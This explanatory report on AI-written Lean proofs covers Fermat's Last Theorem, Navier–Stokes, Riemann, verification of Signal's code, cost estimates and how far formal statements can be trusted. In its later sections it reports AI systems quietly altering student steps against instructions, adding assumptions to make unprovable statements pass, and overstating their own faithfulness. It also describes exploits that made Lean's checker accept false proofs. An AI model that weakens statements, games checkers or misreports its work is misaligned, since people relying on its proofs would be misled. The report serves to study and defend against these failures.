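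The run began early on 7 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. At about 10 p.m. on 17 August an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked every theorem that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The final graph has 29,511 theorems, and the proof files contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

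The agents greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They had estimated that Ribet's theorem would take months. On the tenth day, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had estimated would take "weeks", mostly because a proof it had already written contained the hard part.

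The only Lean or mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority") or offered encouragement. Anthropic hasn't published how many hours they spent, and a full count would include the time spent building Prove2Me and the software that ran the agents.

The agents also relied heavily on existing work. They followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which simplifies Wiles's proof. They built on mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalization projects.

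Because Lean had checked each card separately, the team still had to show that the pieces fitted together. It recompiled all the cards outside the platform and then built them as a single project. An outside tool, comparator, confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and another, nanoda, checked the result with an independent version of Lean's proof checker. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London also compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool.

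A clean build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours. That is around a ninth of the computing time used to verify Flyspeck's inequalities, though on newer chips.

Buzzard leads the human project to formalize the same theorem. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes it as a five-year project with British public funding, running from October 2024 to September 2029. Five years is about 166 times as long as eleven days, but the two projects have different aims. By 2029, Buzzard's team plans to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, and to assume those for now rather than prove them. The project follows a more modern argument, people review every change, and the general parts go into mathlib for others to use.

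Claude proved all the intermediate results, but only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. Anthropic's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the corresponding general theorem. Buzzard still called the achievement "extraordinary" and judged such proofs robust enough to build on.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow, but in the autumn AI systems formalized proofs they had just found themselves.

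A long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had constructed such a breakdown in a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

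The researchers did more here than Anthropic's researchers did for Fermat. They assigned different variants of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

The whole Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, which are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model writes. OpenAI has not said how many tokens or agents the 17 hours of Lean work took. It has published the Lean files, so anyone can re-check them (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

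The Riemann hypothesis says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the proof has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. He published no conventional paper because the prose version he drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. He admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

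The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proved mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Volunteers could do this so quickly because the statement was already in mathlib and experts had reviewed it. Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, according to Maier, but none had rejected the proof.

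Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used, which Grey Enlightenment complains about in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). He gives no separate time for the Lean work, so the six weeks cover both finding the proof and formalizing it.

In a much smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions, with agents cooperating through Prove2Me, to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. It took three days. If each subscription cost $200 a month, the total was at most $600, though a flat subscription price may not cover what heavy use costs the company.

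The table includes the Imperial College plan for comparison. Its line count is an early community estimate, not a measurement.

| Proof | What existed beforehand | Elapsed time | Lines of Lean | Money | Human time | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, by Claude | Published proof, mathlib, 106 adapted files | 11 days, apart from the failed attempts | 13 million (10.5 million without boilerplate) | No price published; about 6 billion output tokens | Not published | Anthropic, with two outside tools; Buzzard |
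| Vinogradov, by Claude | Published proof | 3 days | Not published | Three subscriptions | Not published | Not reported |
| Navier–Stokes, Lean step only | An AI-written proof, 166 pages as published | 17 hours | Not published | Not published | Not published | OpenAI; the files are public |
| Riemann, by Alpöge and Claude | mathlib, but no known proof | About 6 weeks, including the search for the proof | 17 million | Not published | Alpöge, for about 6 weeks | Lean and mathlib volunteers |
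| Fermat, Imperial College plan | Published proof, mathlib | 5 years, for part of the proof | More than 1 million expected | Five-year public grant | Not published | Human reviewers |

### Hours against dollars

The best-known claim about these costs comes from the mathematician John D. Cook. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, argued that the cost of formalization had fallen by four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times. He started from a 2005 rule of thumb by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. He then supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's paper has 166 pages, so the human effort would be

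166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 person-hours.

Dividing by OpenAI's 17 hours gives about 7,800, which is close to four orders of magnitude.

The division compares 132,800 hours of work with 17 hours of elapsed time for an unknown number of agents. If 100 agents took part, they worked a total of 1,700 hours, and the ratio falls to 78. If all 10,000 agents from the search for the proof took part, they worked 170,000 hours, more than Cook's estimate for people.

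Cook's human estimate of 800 hours a page is probably too high as well. Flyspeck took about 20 person-years for a 300-page proof, including all the work on its computer calculations. That is roughly 133 hours a page at 2,000 hours a year. At that rate, the 166 pages would take about 22,000 hours.

Money is a fairer unit because it can cover both labor and machine time. At $100 an hour, or $200,000 a person-year, Cook's estimate comes to $13.3 million and the Flyspeck rate to $2.2 million. OpenAI has not published the cost of the Lean step. A commenter on Cook's post put it at $1 million to $2 million but gave no source.

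OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means $2 million to $9 million, and the Lean step cost as much per hour as the 88 hours before it, then the Lean step cost roughly $0.4 million to $1.7 million. This would make it 8 to 34 times cheaper than Cook's estimate for people, but only 1.3 to 6 times cheaper than the cost at the Flyspeck rate. The step could have cost far less if OpenAI used fewer agents for it. But Cook's ratio would hold for money only if the whole step cost about $1,700, the price of 17 hours of one person's time.

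OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the Fermat run cost. Spending $2 million to $9 million on 130 billion output tokens works out at $15 to $70 per million, including the cost of what the agents read. At that rate, Claude's six billion tokens would have cost between $90,000 and $420,000. This is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because the two companies' models and accounting surely differ. It also excludes salaries, which would add about $85,000 for five people working for a month at $100 an hour.

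The community estimated that a human-written proof would take a million lines. At 8,800 to 25,000 lines per person-year, that is 40 to 114 person-years, or $8 million to $23 million, which would make Claude's proof about 20 to 250 times cheaper. This range depends on several guesses, and the million lines were meant to be better and more reusable than Claude's. Still, a saving of one or two orders of magnitude fits the evidence much better than a saving of four.

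None of these costs includes building mathlib. If mathlib took 100 to 200 person-years, that is $20 million to $40 million of work at the same $200,000 a year. Every project in the table except perhaps the smallest clearly depended on it. AI systems might build such a library more cheaply, though. The Fermat agents built a good deal of missing background, including theories of modular curves and several related objects.

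AI has made a bigger difference to calendar time than to cost. The seL4 and Flyspeck teams could not have finished in two weeks on any budget, because there were too few specialists to hire and the work was hard to divide. Dozens of AI agents can start on the same day, and a shared graph lets them divide the work as finely as the mathematics allows.

### Why the proofs run so long

Claude's Fermat proof is more than five times as long as mathlib. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are boilerplate that a program generated at the top of the files to switch off automatic rules, so that each proof would behave the same way wherever it ran.

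Duplication also makes the proof longer. The agents proved each card in isolation, so they often reproved the same small fact instead of looking for it elsewhere. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof about two weeks after the run, and Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material in other files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. If the boilerplate and the copies do not overlap, the proof would have about 8 million lines without them, which is still eight times the community's estimate for the human version.

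The individual proofs are also longer than human ones, though not by as much. Without the boilerplate, the Fermat proof has about 19 lines for each theorem or supporting lemma, and the Riemann proof has about 21. Mathlib has between 5 and 9 lines per theorem, depending on whether blank lines and comments count. Most of the length therefore comes from the number of statements. A person would look for a general lemma that covers many cases, since typing is slow and someone else has to read the result, but the agents had little reason to do so.

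Page counts don't help predict these lengths. The 1995 exposition that Claude followed has 154 pages, which gives about 84,000 lines of Lean per page, compared with about 1,700 lines per page for Flyspeck. But those 154 pages cite much earlier work that Claude also had to formalize. The Riemann proof has only about 68 lines per page of Alpöge's unpublished draft, so the Lean version may be hardly longer than the prose. In that case, either the argument itself is enormous or Claude's prose is as repetitive as its Lean. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively, probably soon.

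Lines of proof were already a poor measure of effort when people wrote them, and they are close to useless for AI systems. At the rates of the earlier projects, 13 million lines would take 520 to 1,480 person-years, more than ten times the community's estimate for the human project. Conversely, at Claude's pace of about 1.2 million lines a day, the 200,000 lines of the original seL4 proof would take four hours, but nothing in the Fermat run supports that prediction.

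Tokens are a better measure, where projects publish them. The Fermat run used about 460 output tokens for each finished line, and a line of Lean is probably 15 to 20 tokens long, so well over 90% of the output must have gone into reasoning, messages and failed attempts. The run used about 200,000 output tokens per theorem in the final graph, or roughly $3 to $14 at the prices above. Theorems vary widely in difficulty, so this average is not a safe estimate for another subject.

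The extra length also makes a proof take more work to maintain. When the team moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair. Over 900 files exceed mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and the named theorems are too specialised for the library. Mathlib's reviewers don't have the capacity to review them anyway, with more than 2,600 proposed changes open by mid-2026. Anthropic can leave the Fermat proof on an old version of Lean, though, because nobody will ever need to change the theorem.

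## AI-written proofs about software: measured time and cost

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents had proved security properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging app. The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, half as many as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust because they describe what the code should do and how the processor behaves, whereas Fermat's theorem takes one line to state.

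DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. Several smaller projects have published their costs or a comparison with human work, though most of the comparisons are estimates.

### What the agents proved about Signal

Signal's protocol, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use, is the set of rules by which two phones agree on secret keys and keep changing them during a conversation. In simplified form, each phone computes the next key from the current one using a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then deletes the old key. A thief who copies the fifth key can compute the sixth but not the fourth, so earlier messages stay secret (forward secrecy). The phones also regularly mix in new secrets that the thief has not seen, and from then on the thief can't compute the keys (post-compromise security).

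Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, had already proved post-compromise security for the protocol's main key-changing mechanism as specified. But an implementation of a sound protocol can still be insecure, for example if it fails to delete an old key. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, claim the first proofs that connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They worked on the compiled code of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design used in most phones. Because DeepMind started from the machine code, the proofs don't require trusting the compiler. The seL4 proof originally stopped at the C code, and extending it to machine code took about 2 more person-years.

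The work went roughly as follows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026):

1. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles, such as writing specifications or proofs.
2. Agents wrote a formal description of AArch64 instructions, registers, memory and system calls, and of how Linux runs a program.
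3. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
4. Agents running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and about 5.3 million show that the machine code behaves as the specifications require.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to examine.

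The description of the processor plays the role that a world model plays in guaranteed-safe AI, and small errors in it matter. An AArch64 program can use the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit register on their own, and writing to them sets the upper 32 bits to zero. If a register holds 2³² + 5 and the program adds 1 using only the lower half, the register then holds 6. A description that left the upper half unchanged would give 2³² + 6, and proofs based on it might not hold for the real processor. Here, at least, the description can be checked against Arm's published manual.

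There are two kinds of security theorem. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and shows that an attacker who can intercept and recombine messages never learns the secret. A computational proof allows the attacker any efficient calculation and bounds the chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers without a quantum computer. A separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum attacker.

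A weak specification could allow buggy code to pass, so the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions. In both cases it obtained a machine-checked proof that the code violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is better evidence than a failure to find a proof of security, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a *Wired* article that blurs this difference by reporting that the old versions "could not be formally verified".

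Two bugs are still a small test, and the team chose them itself. Planting several hundred small errors at random and counting how many the theorems rule out would show much more about the specifications.

### What the proofs assume and leave out

The result is much narrower than the "complete formal proof" of Signal's encryption code that Tom's Hardware describes. According to EconoTimes, the team verified a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. It did not verify all of libsignal, and it left out key generation. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that the proofs don't cover group chats or people who use several devices, and that the team assumed certain cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code. The proofs also don't cover the rest of the Signal app, WhatsApp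 or Google Messages.

Leaving out key generation is a serious limitation for users, though a reasonable one for a first attempt. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read every message even though all the theorems held. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), which presents a different tool called CryptoProver, cites a past case in which a faulty change to OpenSSL, a common encryption library, made the keys on Debian Linux systems guessable.

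Libnanews' *Signal* describes the low-level cryptography as entering the proofs through "contracts and assumptions". A contract states what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. The proof of the surrounding code can rely on that guarantee without including the function's implementation. Verifying the function separately would remove the assumption, so these gaps are easier to close than an error in the security specification would be.

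### Four weeks, and an undisclosed cost

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced the work in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, where they compare the four weeks with the years that expert teams have historically needed. The comparison is their own and is with past projects in general, including seL4 and CompCert, because nobody has verified this code by hand. Tom's Hardware reports that seL4 took "twenty years" and CompCert six, but these figures are person-years. The seL4 team built and verified its kernel in a little over four calendar years.

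The paper has nine authors. If all of them worked on it full time for four weeks and nobody else helped, the human effort was about 0.7 person-years, compared with 20.5 for verifying seL4. The gap would still be large if the real figure were several times higher. But the seL4 team had to build most of its own tools and proved the full behaviour of a kernel. DeepMind proved selected security properties and started with Lean, strong general models and existing work on Signal.

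The split between specification and proof work has changed even more than the total effort. The seL4 team spent about 0.5 person-years on its two specifications, or 2% of the verification effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that most of their own effort went into specifications, which would be at least 0.35 person-years on the assumption above. The comparison is rough, because the seL4 team also spent time correcting its specifications during the proof, but it suggests that AI removed most of the proof work and left the specification work about the same. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly conclude that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

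The reviewers' workload may also have been heavier than the 1% figure suggests. If that is 1% of the whole Lean development, it comes to about 65,000 lines. With the 26,000 trusted lines added, and assuming no overlap, nine people would each have had to read about 500 lines every working day for four weeks. Few specialists could read dense formal text carefully at that pace while also doing their other work.

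Google declined to tell *Wired* what the project cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). At the Fermat run's rate of about 460 output tokens per finished line, 6.5 million lines would need about 3 billion tokens, or $45,000 to $210,000 at $15 to $70 per million. Nine people working for four weeks at $100 an hour would add $144,000, for a total of roughly $190,000 to $350,000. This is a guess, because proofs about machine code may need many more or fewer tokens per line than number theory, and it leaves out the cost of developing the system. The line count is also uncertain, because the summary attached to DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million" lines, less than half the paper's figure.

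The researchers acknowledged they had a head start, because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. For example, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of Signal's newest key-changing component, which is meant to resist quantum computers. In April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the developers of Lean launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. A team that started on a less studied program would probably need longer than four weeks, mostly to work out what to specify.

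### Smaller projects that report a price or a human baseline

Signal Shot starts from source code in the programming language Rust, as does Microsoft's work on its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. Rust doesn't let one part of a program read or change a value while another part is changing it. A tool called Aeneas uses this rule to translate Rust into ordinary mathematical functions in Lean. For example, a Rust function that adds 1 to a number stored in memory becomes a function that takes x and returns x + 1, or reports a failure if the result doesn't fit. The proof then doesn't have to deal with pointers, which caused so much work for the seL4 team.

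Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, used this method on 16,700 lines of Rust in and around SymCrypt. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, or about 14 per line of Rust, compared with about 27 per line of code for seL4. AI agents wrote proofs without help. They also helped translate the cryptographic standards into Lean, but Ho and colleagues report that this step still needs expert design and review.

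CryptoProver is the only case here with an exact price. Its developers applied it to curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, and it completed a new proof in 11.4 hours with $466.99 in AI model charges. People supplied the contracts for the library's top-level functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts, and CryptoProver found the internal contracts and the proofs.

Finding the right internal contract takes some thought. According to slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, the library's code favours speed over clarity and stores a large number in five 64-bit pieces. Each piece normally fills only about 51 bits, so the program can add two numbers piece by piece without carrying. If multiplication works only when every piece is below 2⁵⁴, a contract for addition that guarantees only the correct sum is true but not enough to verify a later multiplication. It must also guarantee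 that all output pieces are below 2⁵⁴ when all input pieces are below 2⁵³. A large library needs many such bounds, each strong enough for the functions that rely on it.

The $467 doesn't include the time people spent on the top-level contracts and trusted facts. The library already had a proof, so the developers knew one was possible. CryptoProver again left the production code unchanged in a harder test, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before.

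In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), an AI agent wrote both the software and the proof annotations, while a person supervised without writing any code. The result was 77,700 lines in SPARK, a language designed for verification, covering cryptography, secure internet connections and a chat program. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. The prover checks only the conditions that someone has written, so its results don't show that the important conditions were among them.

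Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs in which two references to the same data could interfere. Lean (2026) reports that he wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls took two days.

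That is a speedup of about four or five times, but the baseline is an estimate with no stated method. It implies that Sergey would write 78,000 to 94,000 lines a year by hand, about five times CompCert's rate of 14,000 to 17,000. At CompCert's rate, the 39,000 lines would have taken 2.3 to 2.8 person-years, and the speedup would be more than 20 times. Perhaps Sergey is unusually fast, or a proof written entirely by hand would have been much shorter. Either way, the estimated speedup changes by a factor of about five depending on the baseline.

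The lf-lean project reported a much larger saving. Its developers used AI systems to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook on program verification from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. This took about 2 person-days of human work, against their estimate of at least 2.5 person-years by hand, a factor of about 300 before computing costs. The task suited AI unusually well because one general definition of a faithful translation could cover every statement, and because the originals were already in a formal language, which a team verifying a new program would not have.

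| Project | What people supplied | Time or cost with AI | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code, Signal | Scope and reviewed specifications | 4 weeks, price undisclosed | "Years", from the researchers' general comparison |
| CryptoProver, curve25519-dalek | Top-level contracts and trusted facts | 11.4 hours, $467 | Not given |
| Philipp, SPARK software | Supervision | 20 to 40 times cheaper | Philipp's figure for verification by hand |
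| Sergey, Move borrow checker | New proof strategies | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months, method not stated |
| lf-lean | A definition of a faithful translation | About 2 person-days | At least 2.5 person-years, the developers' estimate |

None of these baselines comes from a team that did the same task without AI. The savings range from 4-fold to 300-fold and are largest where people had the least left to specify.

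### Benchmarks of software proof

Benchmarks avoid invented baselines, but they test smaller tasks. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported that CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, was difficult for every method its developers tried. CLEVER excludes specifications that give away the program. If the specification for sorting a list contained a sorting procedure, the AI system could copy it. CLEVER also excludes specifications so loose that a trivial program would meet them.

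Scores have since risen steeply on other tests. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports 100% on Verina, another benchmark of verified programming, and 94% on 100 tasks from real software. On the real-software tasks, it reports 69% for a competitor, Harmonic's Aristotle, and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Logical Intelligence sells Aleph, so these scores need independent confirmation. They probably show that producing a proof from a given specification is no longer the main obstacle for short programs, but they don't measure whether an AI system would choose the right specification for a large one.

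### Why software lags behind mathematics

Proof assistants have always been hard for people to use. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, attributes this to sparse libraries, poor documentation, and the "tolerance for microscopic pedantry" that the work demands. AI agents have plenty of that tolerance, which helps with both mathematics and software. The remaining difference between the two comes mostly from what is being proved.

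Unlike mathematical theorems, most programs have no complete written statement of what they should do. Cryptography is an exception because it has published standards and decades of research on what security means. Even so, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature". Software has no shared library of specifications comparable to mathlib, although the Lean community has started one for computer science, called CSLib.

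Real programs can also contain code that proof tools can't handle. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its safety rules in marked "unsafe" sections, usually for speed or to control hardware. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that its method, which relies on Aeneas and a similar tool, handles only safe Rust, and that parts of Signal's software would need other tools. The company also rewrote one function in a simpler form to verify it. Working on machine code avoids both problems, because every program ends up as instructions of the same kind. But it makes the proof longer, and about four-fifths of the Signal proof concerns the machine code.

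Unlike a theorem, software also changes, so its proofs may need updating. Cryspen's proofs about Signal run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code and raise an error if the change breaks one. Signal's engineers can maintain and extend these proofs in their normal work, but the proofs cover only a small core. DeepMind's 5.3 million lines describe one compiled program, and even a new version of the compiler could rearrange that program's instructions. Rewriting that part from scratch would cost perhaps $37,000 to $170,000 per release, at the same guessed token prices. Repairing it should usually cost less, and some releases would leave most of the code unchanged. The security specifications would carry over unless the protocol changed.

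Chaudhuri told *Wired* that the method is a long way from covering all the world's software. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that he also doesn't want AI systems to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to candidates setting their own exams. Each new program will therefore need people who understand it well enough to say what it must do.

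## Specifications, definitions and trust: the work left after proofs are automated

When AI systems write the proofs, people still have to decide what to prove and whether to trust the program that checks the proofs. The Signal team spent most of its effort on specifications, and a proof checker can't verify that a specification is the right one.

### Correct proofs of useless statements

The water tank shows how a reasonable definition can make a theorem useless. Suppose the person modelling it accounts for spilling at the rim by defining the level after t seconds as the smaller of m and x + f·t. This describes a real tank better than x + f·t does. But the level now can't exceed m whatever the controller does, so the specification 0 ≤ x ≤ m holds even for a controller that never turns the pump off. The proof takes a line or two and the checker accepts it, but the theorem is no evidence that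 the real tank won't overflow. The definition and the specification each look right alone, so a reviewer has to read them together to find the problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. In the correct formal version, if the set is non-empty, it contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. Swapping the order of "there is an x" and "for every y" gives a statement that is true of any function, because x can be y itself. A third version omits the condition that the set is non-empty and is false, because an empty set has no points.

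Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed. An AI system would fail to prove the false one, and someone might then notice the missing condition. But the swapped version has a one-line proof, so nothing would draw attention to the swap.

Sometimes the fault is in a definition the writer never looked at. Lean treats the numbers in 3/2 as whole numbers by default, and its whole-number division rounds down. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) says that a careless translation of "3/2 = 1.5" can therefore become 3/2 = 1, which Lean can prove. It also cites a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common failure.

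### How often AI systems get the statement wrong

Experts have measured how faithfully formal statements match their sources in a few recent projects, with quite different results. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that turns whole research papers into Lean. Four specialists in mathematical optimization compared its statements with those in 20 papers. They found no discrepancies in 13 papers and 21 unfaithful statements in the other seven, all in code that Lean had accepted without gaps. Most individual statements were right, but about a third of the papers contained at least one error. The share of papers with errors matters more for a world model, where a single wrong definition can undermine the main theorem.

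*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean would not compile the step as written, so the AI system quietly corrected it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. If an engineer's safety requirement contained a mistake, a system like this might formalize a different requirement instead of reporting the mistake.

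The worst reported result comes from a much larger effort. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that this checking failed. It quotes a critic who examined one of the books, for which Meta had claimed 56% of the target statements, and put the accurate share at 0%. One angry critic's view of one book shouldn't be generalized to all 26, but it shows how far an AI system's estimate of its own faithfulness can be from an expert's.

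### Losing the errors that proof used to find

Proving things by hand has always been a way of finding mistakes in specifications, because the people who got stuck on a proof knew what the system was for. About half of the changes the seL4 team made to its specifications during the first refinement proof fixed design errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that specification defects make up a substantial share of the problems that industrial teams find while attempting proofs.

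An AI agent that can't prove a statement may change it instead. Paper2Lean allows some revision while it writes proofs, and restoring an assumption that the source paper makes elsewhere is legitimate. Adding an assumption that the paper never makes is a discrepancy, even if it allows the proof to succeed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project on a result in quantum complexity theory, needed an audit to catch such changes. The audit marks a statement as unfaithful if it has extra hypotheses, altered quantifiers or a weakened conclusion. The auditors also search the code for words such as "bridge", "residual" and "repair", which tend to label pieces that assume the difficult part.

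Other errors occur in code that the specification doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs, and kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break it. *Why Lean?*, a set of notes on Lean projects, reports that 105 million runs on generated inputs found no memory errors in the verified library. The runs did find two flaws that an attacker could have used despite the proofs: a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs depend on, and a denial-of-service flaw in an unverified archive parser.

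### When the checker is wrong

Trust also depends on the checker, and Lean's had several failures in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one in which the checker accepted a short, invalid proof of the theorem. The security company found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

The trick uses a shortcut for long calculations. Lean normally works through a calculation step by step in its logic, but a user can instead have it compile the calculation into machine code, run it and accept the answer as an extra assumption. This is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the logical definition, and for one low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string, it didn't. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could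 therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Because any statement follows from a contradiction, Lean could then prove Fermat's theorem.

Trail of Bits stresses that the core of Lean's checker was not at fault. One command prints the assumptions behind the theorem, and the list included an entry for the compiled calculation beside Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who looked would have seen that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. But people use the shortcut in serious work. According to *Why Lean?*, 27 files of evm-asm, a large verification project for the Ethereum blockchain, used it against the project's own rules, mostly in tests on specific values.

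Lean's core checker also had flaws. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because it mishandled data types defined inside one another. If no field of the inner type used one of its parameters, the checker dropped that parameter without examining it, so a proof could hide invalid content there.

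| Fixed in 2026 | Flaw in Lean's checker | Who found it | The separate checker nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Some hidden definitions could contain undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unexamined parameters in nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Lacked this flaw, but an older version accepted the false proof through another |
| 14 September | The answer to "are these equal?" could depend on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Rejected the false proofs |
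| 14 September | A missing check on whether something was a proposition | Selsam, as above | Accepted the false proof |
| 14 September | A 32-bit counter that overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, as above | Unaffected |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several other fixes from August, including one more for a bug that affected people who used the recommended checking procedure. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

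All the September flaws needed input deliberately built to exploit them, so they matter little to a mathematician checking her own work. They matter more for guaranteed-safe AI, which relies on proofs from an untrusted system. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers likewise class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommend the strictest checks for both.

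### Defences for the checker

The strictest check uses comparator, which Anthropic's team also ran on its Fermat proof. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it, replays it through Lean's checker, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement using only permitted axioms. This would have exposed the Trail of Bits trick, because the extra assumption isn't on the permitted list. It did not stop the false Collatz proof, because the checker it called accepted that proof.

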